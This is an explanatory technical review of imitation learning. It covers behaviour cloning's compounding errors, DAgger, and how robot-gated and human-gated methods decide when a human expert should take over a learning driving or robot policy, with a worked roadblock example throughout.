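# Identifying safety-critical states for human takeover in learning from demonstrations

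## Learning from demonstrations and the need for human takeover

Learning from demonstrations, also called imitation learning, is a form of machine learning in which an agent acquires a skill by copying an expert. Engineers use it for driving, robot manipulation and drone flight, where showing the right behaviour is often easier than programming it or designing a numerical reward. One well-documented weakness is that a small mistake can put the agent in a situation the expert never showed it, where it is more likely to make another. Researchers have responded by letting a human take control for part of the training, and sometimes after it. Since an expert's time is expensive, these methods need a rule for deciding when a takeover is worthwhile.

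### States, policies and behaviour cloning

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) built a short road in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The road has a curve, then a straight section with traffic cones and a single roadblock, then another curve, and there is no other traffic. A simulated car has to reach the end without hitting anything.

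A state consists of the facts about the car's situation at one moment that affect what happens next, such as its speed, its heading, its place in the lane and its distance to the roadblock. In MetaDrive's driving benchmark, the agent receives each state as 259 numbers, of which 240 simulate a laser scan of everything within 50 metres. It then outputs an action, a pair of numbers between −1 and 1 for steering and acceleration. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, usually a neural network. The expert that the agent imitates can be a human, but Cai and colleagues, like many others, used a second network that had learned to drive by trial and error over 20 million simulated steps. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states with the expert's action in each.

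Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use such recordings. It fits the policy by ordinary supervised learning, with the recorded states as inputs and the expert's actions as the correct outputs. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared distance $\|\pi(s)-a\|^2$ between the policy's output $\pi(s)$ and the expert's action $a$, averaged over the recorded states $s$, and the policy never drives during this process.

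Suppose the expert always starts changing lanes forty metres before the roadblock. The cloned policy steers slightly too little at that point. The car is now slightly closer to the block and further to one side than in any recording, so the policy's next output is partly guesswork, and the error grows. A second later, the car is ten metres from the block and still in the wrong lane, a position that appears in no demonstration because the expert was never in it.

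This mismatch is called covariate shift. The inputs the policy receives in use follow a different distribution from those in its training data. Supervised learning normally assumes that the two distributions are the same and that each input is independent of the last. Both assumptions fail here because each action helps determine the next input.

More demonstrations of the same kind do little to teach a policy how to recover from its mistakes. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) used a human's laps to train a policy to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track that floats in space. Extra laps did not reduce the number of falls, since the laps were all much alike and none showed how to recover. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from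 some distance away, so the cloned policy often got stuck against them.

A cloned policy can perform much worse than its expert. In Cai and colleagues' main driving test, a policy trained by behaviour cloning on 2,000 expert steps reached the destination in 33 per cent of runs on unseen maps, compared with 84 per cent for the expert network. In a grid of rooms with doors to open, the figures were 1 and 78 per cent. Two thousand steps is a small dataset, so lack of data must account for some of the gap.

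### How fast the errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the problem can get. Let an episode last $T$ steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, say 1 for every step that the car spends off the road or wrecked. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of the learned policy and $J(\pi^*)$ for that of the expert. Let $e$ be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

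$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 e.$$

The bound is quadratic in $T$ because one mistake can affect every later step. In each of $T$ steps, the policy has a chance of about $e$ of leaving the expert's path, so the chance that it leaves at some point is at most $Te$. After it leaves, its low error rate on the expert's states no longer guarantees anything, so the bound must allow the full cost of 1 for each of the remaining steps, of which there are at most $T$.

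With an error rate of one in a hundred and an episode of a hundred steps ($e = 0.01$, $T = 100$), the extra cost can reach 100. A car that was wrecked at every step would have the same cost, so the bound rules out nothing. Real problems need not be this bad, but quadratic growth does occur. Ross and colleagues quote an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous output. For the same $e$ and $T$, his formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one for a hundred independent predictions.

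### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy was to collect the expert's answers in the states the learner itself reaches. They called the algorithm DAgger, for dataset aggregation.

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the current policy for some episodes. Optionally, toss a weighted coin at every step: with probability $\beta$ the expert's action goes to the controls, otherwise the policy's does. $\beta$ falls from round to round.
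3. For every state visited, record the action that the expert would choose there, whichever action the car actually carried out.
4. Add these pairs to the dataset and keep all the old ones.
5. Train a new policy on the whole dataset and return to step 2. After $N$ rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the roadblock example, the first policy drifts into its bad position ten metres before the block, and the expert labels that state "brake and steer hard left". The next policy can learn from that label. In the kart game, where each round was one lap of about 1,000 states, the policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

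The guarantee improves too, by an amount that depends on how much a single mistake can cost. Let $u$ be the largest increase in total cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert drives from the next step to the end. Now imagine an episode driven wholly by the expert, and hand it over to the policy one step at a time. Each handover adds cost only if the policy's action differs from the expert's in that step, which happens with average probability $e$, and then it adds at most $u$. Over $T$ handovers the extra cost is at most $uTe$. For DAgger the full statement is

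$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uTe + O(1),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the best policy of the sequence, $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with $T$, and the number of rounds is of order $uT$, up to logarithmic factors.

With $e = 0.01$, $T = 100$ and $u = 1$, the main term for DAgger is 1, compared with 100 for behaviour cloning. The comparison slightly favours DAgger, because an error of 0.01 may be harder for it to reach. For behaviour cloning, $e$ is the error on the expert's own states, whereas for DAgger it is the error of the best single policy on all the states that the successive policies visited, including recoveries.

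The value $u = 1$ also assumes that the expert can correct a mistake almost at once. That holds on the open straight, where a small steering error does little harm, but not beside the roadblock. A car that crashes at step 10 stays wrecked for the other 90 steps whatever the expert does, so $u$ and the main term are both about 90, and DAgger loses nearly all of its advantage. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that $u$ can be of order $T$ in the worst case. Because $u$ is a maximum, a single place on the road where nobody can undo a mistake is enough to make it large.

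Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth comes partly from how the policy is trained. The extra cost of behaviour cloning grows only linearly with $T$ if training maximises the probability that the policy gives to the expert's actions (the logarithmic loss), the expert is deterministic, and one policy from a class that contains the expert is used at every time step. Under these conditions, interaction with the expert brings no improvement in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the imitator worse. They still expect interaction to help in practice and regard the existing theory as too coarse to explain its benefits.

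Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much more pessimistic result for actions that can take any value in a range, such as a steering angle. They constructed problems in which the learned policy's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The expert in these problems is smooth and deterministic, and the system damps out disturbances by itself. But the demonstrations fit two different systems, and any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert closely destabilises one of them. Simchowitz and colleagues found ways to avoid this failure, such as policies that commit to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies that technique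 together with more exploratory data collection. Plain behaviour cloning also avoids the failure if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. Where the system amplifies disturbances, however, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

These are worst cases, and the walking robot, whose actions are also continuous, shows that they are not inevitable. $T^2$ is therefore best read as a warning about what can happen when a policy is trained only on demonstrations that go well. The theory limits how often a policy errs, but it counts a collision with the roadblock the same as any other error.

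### Two problems with DAgger

DAgger obtains labels in dangerous states by letting a partly trained policy drive into them. Its guarantee covers the best policy after many rounds and does not cover the policies used in earlier rounds. This did not matter in the kart game, where the simulator put the kart back on the track after each fall, but the early rounds are dangerous on a real road.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that the weighted coin offers little protection. When Kelly and colleagues ran DAgger on a driving task for comparison, they set $\beta$ to 0.85 and multiplied it by 0.85 after each round. At the start, the chance that the expert controls the car for ten consecutive steps, roughly what it might take to get past a roadblock, is about 20 per cent. By the fifth round it is about 3 in 10,000. The policy may well act correctly in the steps it gets,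 but the coin is no more likely to give the expert control near a roadblock than on an empty straight. A higher $\beta$ makes training safer but brings DAgger closer to behaviour cloning, which it becomes at $\beta = 1$. Kelly and colleagues doubted that a satisfactory setting always exists. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) raises the same objection to the version in which the human only supplies labels, because someone who never has the controls cannot prevent a crash.

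The other problem is the human effort that labelling takes. Twenty rounds of the kart game require about 20,000 labels. The Mario experiment used 100,000, which was feasible because a program supplied them. Goecks and colleagues describe a drone project in which the human labelled each flight afterwards from a slowed-down replay. This takes time and rules out correction during the flight. People also give poorer labels when their actions do not move the vehicle. Much of the effort goes into states that the policy already handles, and Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025) call this a waste of resources in *ASKDAGGER*.

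That complaint has a theoretical counterpart. According to *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024), interactive methods cannot in general beat behaviour cloning when labelling effort is measured in whole trajectories. When it is measured in single states, a variant of DAgger that asks for one label per round provably does better, as long as recovering from a mistake is easy. A method can therefore gain by choosing which states to have labelled, but the proof does not extend to places like the roadblock, where recovery is impossible.

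Ross and colleagues' results hint that the expert should sometimes have the controls. In the Mario game, DAgger with no expert control after the first round covered an average distance of 2,980 per stage, out of roughly 4,250. With a $\beta$ that halved each round, it went only slightly farther, covering 3,030. They suggested that the expert's occasional actions freed Mario from places where he was stuck, which made the data more varied.

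### Takeovers and gates

A takeover replaces the coin with a decision that depends on the situation. The expert drives for a stretch, with full control, and then hands back. The rule that governs this is the gate. One can write it as a function $g$ that equals 1 when the expert has control and 0 when the policy has it, so that the action the car carries out is

$$a_t = g_t\,a^{\text{expert}}_t + (1-g_t)\,a^{\text{policy}}_t.$$

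Many methods then train the policy only on the initial demonstrations and the steps with $g_t = 1$. The gate therefore keeps the car safe during training and selects the data used to train the next policy.

In human-gated methods, of which HG-DAgger is the standard example, the expert watches the agent and decides when to step in. These methods use a person's ability to anticipate problems, but they require constant attention. In Cai and colleagues' driving test, the HG-DAgger expert had to monitor 2,000 steps to drive in about 900 of them. As the policy improves, the expert spends a larger share of the time watching without acting. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) add in *ThriftyDAgger* that human gating breaks down when a few people must oversee many robots, as in a warehouse or a fleet of self-driving taxis, and that people can be unreliable judges of when a robot needs help. Human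 gating also requires an expert who can react in time, which Kelly and colleagues name as a limit of HG-DAgger.

In robot-gated methods, the agent requests the takeover, and the expert can do something else until the request comes. Safety then depends on the gate making a request when one is needed. If the car approaches the roadblock on a collision course and the gate makes no request, that is a missed state, and there may be nobody watching. A request on the empty straight, where the policy would have managed, is a false request. It interrupts the expert and yields a demonstration of something the policy could already do. A gate that requests takeover more readily will generally miss fewer states but make more false requests.

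Every gate decides when to give the expert control and when to return it to the policy. A robot-gated method has to request a takeover using only the state and the action its own policy proposes. To return control, it can also check whether the policy would now do the same as the expert. The request is therefore the harder decision, because there is no expert action to compare with the policy's. At the roadblock, a request ten metres before the block may come too late for any driver, and returning control while the car is still swinging round the block leaves the policy in control at a position and heading that it may not have been trained on.

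## What makes a state safety-critical

A state is safety-critical when a wrong action there is likely to cause serious or irreversible harm. A gate needs a more exact criterion that a computer can evaluate. At least four are in use: how much the choice of action matters, whether the agent can still recover, how likely its current policy is to fail, and what the expert does. In the roadblock example, the criteria pick out different stretches of road.

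### The choice of action matters greatly

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if acting at random there would turn out much worse than acting optimally. Their measure uses a Q-function, a learned function that scores an action in a state by its expected later consequences. If $Q(s,a)$ is the score of action $a$ in state $s$, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions and $t$ is a threshold that the designer chooses, then $s$ is critical when

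$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t.$$

Suppose the car can hold its course, accelerate, steer left or brake. On the open straight, these actions score 10, 9, 9 and 8. The mean is 9, so the gap between best and mean is 1. Twenty metres before the roadblock, in the blocked lane, braking and steering left still score 10, but holding course and accelerating score −90. The mean is now −40 and the gap is 50. Any threshold between 1 and 50 separates the two states.

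*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) uses the variance of the scores instead, which is 0.5 on the straight and 2,500 before the block. Two states can have the same variance but different gaps. The variance is 1,875 whether one action in four is fatal (10, 10, 10, −90) or only one in four is safe (10, −90, −90, −90), but the gap is 25 in the first case and 75 in the second.

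Huang and colleagues wanted to show people a few informative states before they supervise a policy. In their first user study, 72 participants saw hand-picked states from the video game Pong and said where they would take control. Participants' trust fell significantly when they saw the policy choose a wrong action in a critical state, but not when the set of states omitted a critical one or included a harmless one. Almost half of those who had only seen the policy act correctly would still have taken over in a critical state.

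The second study had 60 participants and two trained highway policies, one crashing about once per 700 steps and the other about once per 640. Some participants saw ten critical states from each policy, while others saw a one-minute drive or ten random states. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy. Their trust ratings leaned the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is decent evidence that people learn something about a policy from high-gap states, but the study did not test whether those states are dangerous.

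Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, argue that states with a large gap between action scores are often not safety-critical. A car that follows another at a safe distance, with traffic on both sides, has a large gap because one action is good and several end in a collision, yet nothing is wrong. If the car is five metres from a roadblock at full speed, all four actions might score −90, so the gap is zero despite the danger.

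The boxed-in car is the lesser problem for a gate, since it really is one mistake away from a crash. The bigger problem is that the gap is zero just before a collision. This is correct in that no driver could help any more, but a gate based on the gap will not request a takeover at that point, so it has to make the request earlier.

The gap also depends on which actions go into the average. Spielberg and Azaria (2018) point out in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* that even an empty straight road can count as critical, because a sudden swerve might hit a wall. Adding hard left and right swerves, each valued at −90, to the four actions on the open straight lowers the mean to −24 and raises the gap from 1 to 34, although the car is no worse off. Spielberg and Azaria suggest giving more weight to plausible actions.

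Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, follow that idea through by considering only small errors around the expert's action $a^*$. In simplified notation, let $F(s,a)$ be a learned score that rises with the chance of failure. The criticality of a state is then

$$C_\epsilon(s) = \max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon} F(s,a^*+\delta) - F(s,a^*),$$

where $\delta$ is the error and $\epsilon$ its largest permitted size in each component of the action. A second network learns to find the most damaging error within that limit. In a simulated hammering task, the score peaked while the gripper was lining up over the handle, before it had touched anything. Huang and colleagues' gap missed this phase and peaked during contact. On the road, a slight steering error matters little on the open straight, where the driver can correct it, and a great deal alongside the block. The result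 depends on $\epsilon$, which Ciftci and colleagues set to 0.20 in one simulator and 0.005 in another, with actions scaled from −1 to 1 in both.

Using the gap as a gate has a further difficulty, because Huang and colleagues compute it from the Q-function that the policy learned in training. If the car has never met a roadblock, that function may well give the actions similar values in front of one, such as 10, 9, 9 and 8. Huang and colleagues say that the human should take control immediately in a state that the human considers critical but the policy does not identify as critical. Somebody is watching in their setting and can do this, but a robot-gated method would miss the state.

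### Recovery is impossible or costly

Another definition comes from work on robots that practise a task repeatedly and need a person to reset the scene when something goes wrong. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) call a state irreversible if the robot cannot get back from it to the states where the task normally starts, as when its arm has pushed an object off the table. Every later state is then irreversible too, so a person can find the first irreversible state in a recording by binary search, which means checking about ten states for a thousand steps.

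Xie and colleagues' agent learns to avoid irreversible states and calls for human help once it is in one. On simulated manipulation tasks it needed about 100 calls in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. At the roadblock, the wrecked car is in an irreversible state, and so is the undamaged car five metres away at full speed. A person called in either state can only deal with the aftermath. To prevent the crash, the gate has to act in the last state from which a driver can still recover.

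*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) checks whether the robot could return to its starting position before it takes an action. It trains a second policy to bring the robot back, together with a Q-function $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$. If a successful return earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, this function estimates the probability of returning after action $a$ in state $s$. When its value falls below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the robot does not carry out the action and the reset policy takes control. In a small grid world, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent without lengthening training.

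Such a check should correctly reject "hold course" and accept "brake" twenty metres before the block. But it measures what the reset policy can undo, which is very little early in training, so the check labels many harmless states unsafe. Eysenbach and colleagues found no practical way to establish that no policy could recover from a state. Instead, they treat a state as irreversible after a set number of failed resets.

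Some methods use familiarity as a proxy for recoverability. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) ends a training episode as soon as the agent leaves the set of states that the expert tends to visit. This works well for the paper's main aim, faster learning, but it is a poor test of danger. It would stop a car that is in the wrong lane ten metres before the block, where the expert never goes, but it would also stop a car that changed lanes unusually early and was in no trouble. It would accept the narrow gap beside the block because the expert drives through it every time.

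Recordings of failures give more direct information about harm, although a run that ends in a crash also contains many harmless moments. In *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Prabhakar and Billard (2021) treat a point from a failed run as safe if successful runs also pass through it. In the road example, this would mark the first curve as safe, because every run shares it, and the last metres in the blocked lane as unsafe. In a preliminary test with a simulated robot and a single obstacle, the method located the obstacle but also rated another area as less safe because few successful runs had crossed it, so the ratings still partly reflected unfamiliarity.

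### The current policy is likely to fail

Risk is the estimated chance that the current policy $\pi$ will fail if it stays in control:

$$r(s) = 1 - P(\pi \text{ completes the task from } s).$$

ThriftyDAgger requests help partly on this basis. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes ThriftyDAgger's risky states, where the estimated probability of completing the task is low, from its novel states, where several trained policies disagree.

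Forty metres before the roadblock, an early policy that steers too little might have a 0.7 risk of crashing. After more training, that risk might fall to 0.02. The state is then no longer safety-critical, even though the position, speed and roadblock are the same. This is useful for a gate because the expert doesn't need to take over where the policy is unlikely to crash.

Risk is less convenient as a definition of danger because it counts failures of every kind. A car that stops on the empty straight and never moves again has a risk of 1 but harms nobody. A low value is also only as reliable as the estimate behind it. If the car is estimated to pass the block safely in 98 per cent of runs but the true figure is 80 per cent, the error is far more dangerous than it would be on the straight, because the car could hit the block.

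### The expert's behaviour marks the state

Cai and colleagues needed a yardstick for safety-critical states when they evaluated AIM, their robot-gated method that learns when to ask from past interventions. They used the length of the expert's action vector. A driving state counts as safety-critical if

$$\sqrt{a_{\text{steer}}^2 + a_{\text{accel}}^2} > 0.5,$$

which they describe as a sudden brake or a sharp turn. With a network as the expert, they could look up its action even in states where the agent was driving, which makes the yardstick very cheap to apply.

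The expert in the blocked lane, ten metres before the roadblock, might steer at 0.8 and brake at −0.9. This action vector has a length of 1.2, so the state correctly counts as safety-critical. Alongside the block, the expert steers straight with a little throttle, say (0, 0.1), so the state does not count, even though a small swerve would hit the block. A road beside a sheer drop is the extreme case, because a wrong action is fatal but the right one, going straight, has a length close to zero.

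The rule also includes states it should not, such as a routine sharp bend with plenty of room on both sides, if the expert steers at 0.6. Brisk acceleration on an empty road, at (0, 0.9), also counts because squaring removes the difference between throttle and brake.

Ciftci and colleagues compared their own measure with one based on action size. This alternative treats small actions, rather than large ones, as critical because delicate manipulation uses smaller movements than reaching through free space. In the hammering task, it spiked at every change of phase, whether or not the moment was critical. Two groups have now interpreted action size in opposite ways, which suggests that it depends more on the task than on danger.

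Alternatively, a rule about the physical situation can define which states are safety-critical. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) marks safety-critical states in a simulated landing task by rate of descent and closeness to the ground. The equivalent for the roadblock would be distance divided by closing speed, and for the drop it would be distance to the edge. Such rules work only for hazards that someone has anticipated.

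People can also label states directly, or rate afterwards how late a takeover came. Du and Driggs-Campbell trained a classifier on human judgements of whether a highway scene was dangerous, then used it to guide a program that searches for ways to make a driving policy crash. In one of two set-ups, the median share of steps that violated a formal safety standard was 32 per cent with the classifier, against 21 per cent when the distance to the car ahead guided the search. Using Huang and colleagues' gap as the guide had increased the share only slightly over that distance rule. The comparison is small, but it favours asking people about danger directly.

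### Danger in the state and incompetence in the policy

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up how much harm a wrong action would do with how likely the policy is to choose one. Their product, expected harm, is a reasonable basis for ranking requests, but it hides the difference between the two. For example, expected harm is 0.5 both when a policy errs half the time and each error does 1 unit of harm, and when it errs once in 200 times and each error does 100 units. The first case calls for more teaching, while the second may call for close supervision, however good the policy already is.

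| | The policy will probably act correctly | The policy will probably act wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **A wrong action would do serious harm** | A well-trained car passes the roadblock. No takeover if the estimate of its competence is reliable; otherwise supervision for safety. | A car heads for the roadblock in the blocked lane. Takeover for safety, and for teaching. |
| **A wrong action would do little harm** | A well-trained car drives along the open straight. No takeover. | A car weaves along the open straight. Takeover for teaching only, with no urgency. |

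The expert needs to take over for safety in the top right cell, and has to do so in time. Teaching is worthwhile in both right-hand cells, but correcting the weaving car can wait until the expert is free, or a person can label the recording later. The top left cell is the hardest to decide, because leaving the policy in control there means relying on an estimate of its competence, and an error in that estimate could be dangerous.

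Irreversibility and the measure based on small errors are mainly about the rows. Risk combines rows and columns, since a policy's failure can be harmless or disastrous. Novelty is a clue to the column only, because a policy is more likely to err in a state unlike its training data, but an error on an unfamiliar stretch of empty road may do no harm. Action discrepancy, the distance between the agent's action and the expert's, is also a clue to the column, but it can mislead. If there is room on both sides of the block, an agent that goes left when the expert would go right has a large discrepancy but has made no mistake.

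### What a detection rate measures

A detection rate is the share of safety-critical states in which the gate makes a request. The definition of safety-critical determines which states count in the denominator, so changing the definition can greatly change the rate.

In a hypothetical run on the roadblock course, the expert steers hard for 60 steps in the two curves and 10 steps on the approach to the block, then holds steady for 20 steps alongside it. One gate makes requests only in the 30 steps near the block. If safety-critical means that a small error would cause a crash, and only those 30 steps qualify, the gate detects all of them. The action-length rule instead counts the 70 steps of hard steering as safety-critical, and the gate detects 10 of those, or 14 per cent. A second gate makes requests whenever the expert would steer hard. It detects all the safety-critical steps under the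 action-length rule but only 33 per cent under the crash-based definition, because it makes no requests in the 20 steps beside the block.

Cai and colleagues report a related figure, the deviation ratio. They use their action-length rule to identify safety-critical states, then calculate the share of those states in which the agent's action differs from the expert's by more than a set amount. A falling ratio means the agent increasingly turns and brakes when the expert does. The ratio does not count requests, and it excludes all states where the safe action is to hold steady.

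If a state is safety-critical when the current policy is likely to fail there, the number of safety-critical states, which is the denominator of the detection rate, also changes during training. Once the policy has mastered the curves, they are no longer safety-critical, and the states that still are may be on the hardest part of the road. The detection rate can then fall while the car becomes safer, so rates from early and late in training are not directly comparable.

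Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most evaluations of criticality measures penalise false alarms but tend to overlook misses, because they have no ground truth for detecting them. They obtain ground truth in simulation by saving the situation at a given step, letting the policy play on and recording its total reward. They then restart from the saved point many times, replacing the policy's next $n$ actions with random ones, and average the reward. The drop from the original reward to this average is the "true criticality" for $n$ mistakes. True criticality takes too long to compute while an agent is operating, so they relate it statistically to a measure that is quick to compute. From that relationship they derive a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can probably take before the loss exceeds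 a chosen limit.

In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5 per cent of moments with the smallest margins contained 47 per cent of the agent's losses, and the rest occurred at moments that the margin ranked as safer. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising one decision in twenty could prevent about half of the losses. That assumes the supervisor can still save the game at those moments. The margin also describes how much damage random actions would do, whereas the losses come from the policy's own errors.

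## Requesting help in unfamiliar states

A robot-gated method cannot use the expert's action to decide whether to request a takeover, but it can check how closely the current state resembles the training data. A policy is more likely to err in unfamiliar states, so the method can request help in them if it has a way to measure novelty and a sensible threshold.

### Distance to stored data

The most direct measure of unfamiliarity is the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded state. Chernova and Veloso's Confidence-Based Autonomy, which Luijkx and colleagues trace to 2007, combined this distance with the policy's confidence in its own prediction to divide control between the policy and the expert. SHIV, a 2016 method by Laskey and colleagues, used support vectors, the stored examples that mark the edge of a dataset, to reduce the supervisor's work in DAgger.

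In the roadblock example, a car still in the blocked lane ten metres before the block is far from anything in the recordings, so the gate requests help. But a plain distance counts every metre the same, even though a metre along the open straight hardly matters and a metre sideways next to the block decides whether the car crashes. When each state is 259 numbers or a camera image, it is hard to say which differences should count. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, preferred a measure based on neural networks partly because networks cope better with many inputs and large datasets.

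### Disagreement among several policies

That measure uses an ensemble, a group of policies that have all learned the same task. A common version works as follows.

1. Make several new datasets by drawing recordings at random from the demonstrations, with replacement, so that each dataset leaves out some recordings and repeats others.
2. Train one policy on each dataset. Networks that start from different random weights will also differ somewhat, even on identical data.
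3. In each new state, compute the action that every policy proposes.
4. Calculate the variance of these actions.
5. Request a takeover if the variance is above a threshold.

For $K$ policies that propose actions $a_1,\dots,a_K$, the mean action and the variance are

$$\bar a = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k, \qquad v(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k-\bar a)^2.$$

On the open straight, five policies might output steering values of 0.02, 0.01, 0.00, −0.01 and −0.02, where positive values steer left. The mean is 0 and the variance is 0.0002. Ten metres before the roadblock, in the blocked lane, the same policies might output 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.2. The mean is now 0.2, the squared differences from it are 0.36, 0.09, 0.01, 0.16 and 0.16, and the variance is 0.156. With a threshold of 0.02, the gate requests help only in the second state.

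The policies produce nearly the same output on the straight because many recordings cover it. No recordings cover the blocked lane, so each policy extrapolates differently there. The variance should begin to rise soon after the car misses its lane change, and the threshold must be low enough for the variance to cross it while a driver can still avoid the crash.

Menda and colleagues ran a small test of whether the variance reflects unfamiliarity. They fitted several models to eight points on a wavy curve and compared them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Judged by eye, ensembles of ten networks matched the Gaussian process's uncertainty better than a single network with dropout did.

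### DropoutDAgger and EnsembleDAgger

Dropout is a cheaper way to get a spread of actions, because it needs only one network. It switches off a random selection of the network's units, normally just during training. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, left it on afterwards and ran the policy $N$ times on the same state, with different units off each time. They then counted how many of the outputs $a_j$ fell within a distance $\tau$ of the expert's action $a^*$. The policy keeps control if

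$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\|a_j-a^*\|\le\tau\}\ \ge\ p,$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for an output that is close enough and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the share required. Suppose that the five outputs in the blocked lane came from one such network and that the expert would steer at 0.8. With $\tau=0.3$ and $p=0.6$, which Menda and colleagues used in their experiments, only 0.8 and 0.5 are close enough. That is a share of 0.4, so the expert acts.

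They tried the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and on a simulated car that had to find its way out of a room using noisy laser readings. They measured safety by the total reward that the policy and the expert earned together during training. In both tasks, this reward stayed about as high as when the expert acted alone, and the policy still learned at least about as fast as under the other versions of DAgger. Reward is a weak measure of safety for a running robot, which has no accident to avoid. The method also requires tuning $\tau$, $p$ and the share of units to switch off.

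In EnsembleDAgger, the same researchers replaced dropout with an ensemble and split the test in two. The policy acts only if

$$\|\bar a-a^*\|^2\le\tau \quad\text{and}\quad v(s)\le\chi.$$

Menda and colleagues call the first condition the discrepancy rule, with threshold $\tau$, and the second the doubt rule, with threshold $\chi$. The discrepancy rule comes from an earlier method, SafeDAgger, and they argue that it cannot work well with one fixed threshold. A threshold strict enough for the stretch alongside the block would constantly interrupt the policy on the open straight. Ideally the threshold would tighten near danger, but the agent does not know where the danger is. They therefore assume that experts stay away from danger, so that unfamiliar states tend to be closer to it.

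They tested the two rules separately on a simulated pendulum that the controller had to balance upright. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the thresholds so that each rule let the policy act in the same share of all possible states. The states where the policy acted were close to the labelled ones under the doubt rule but scattered under the discrepancy rule, including some in dangerous regions where the policy matched the expert by chance. In a second experiment with fixed thresholds, the doubt rule had no failures in 30 repetitions of six training rounds. Both versions of the discrepancy rule had failures, and the stricter one had fewer but learned more slowly.

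On HalfCheetah, the doubt rule again gave the better trade-off between what the policy learned and how well the policy and expert performed together. Using both rules made training more cautious but improved the learned policy at only one of the five settings, and only slightly.

Menda and colleagues acknowledge that these results come from tasks in which the central assumption holds. *EnsembleDAgger*'s full test compares the policy with the expert, so the expert has to provide an action at every time step, according to *CubeDAgger* (2025). A program can do this easily, but a human would have to keep driving even while the policy had control. The test's doubt rule needs no expert action, so a robot-gated method can use it to request help.

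### A threshold learned from human takeovers

*EnsembleDAgger* left open how to choose the threshold on doubt. In HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues recorded the ensemble's doubt each time the human took over. They set the threshold $\tau$ to the mean of the last quarter of these values, because the later takeovers involved policies closer to the final one. If the last quarter consisted of four takeovers, at doubts of 0.02, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.10, $\tau$ would be 0.06. The threshold was for use after training, when doubt above $\tau$ could indicate that a more conservative controller should take over from the policy.

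In the driving task, the car had to weave between parked cars spaced about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. Kelly and colleagues started the finished policy in simulated states with doubt below the threshold and in others with doubt above it. From the low-doubt states, it collided about 0.6 times per kilometre and left the road 0.6 times per kilometre. From the high-doubt states, those rates rose to 7.5 and 12. This is good evidence that doubt can track danger in driving. The contrast may be somewhat inflated, because some of the cars may have started off the road. Starting positions ranged up to six metres either side of the median, but the two lanes were only six metres wide in total.

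They also trained policies on a real car, with a safety driver on board and a virtual road and obstacles. On five test layouts, the HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the behaviour cloning policy collided once and left the road six times. With so few runs, the differences could easily be partly due to luck. They then used the doubt threshold to classify the space around the car as free or occupied on 40 random layouts, and the learned value was close to the best available. In the layout shown in detail, tripling the threshold made dangerous areas count as safe, and dividing it by three made safe areas count as dangerous.

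A gate with its threshold at the mean, however, can miss states in which the human would take over. In the example with four takeovers, two happened at doubts below 0.06, so this gate would have missed both. A lower threshold would catch more, but we cannot estimate how many false requests it would cause from the takeover log, which contains no doubt values from the times when the human was content to let the policy drive.

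### When several actions are correct

Ensemble gates have done less well in later comparisons on robot manipulation. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) attributes this to states where more than one action is right. Menda and colleagues had assumed that the expert mostly takes the same action in a given state, but demonstrations often contain several good solutions.

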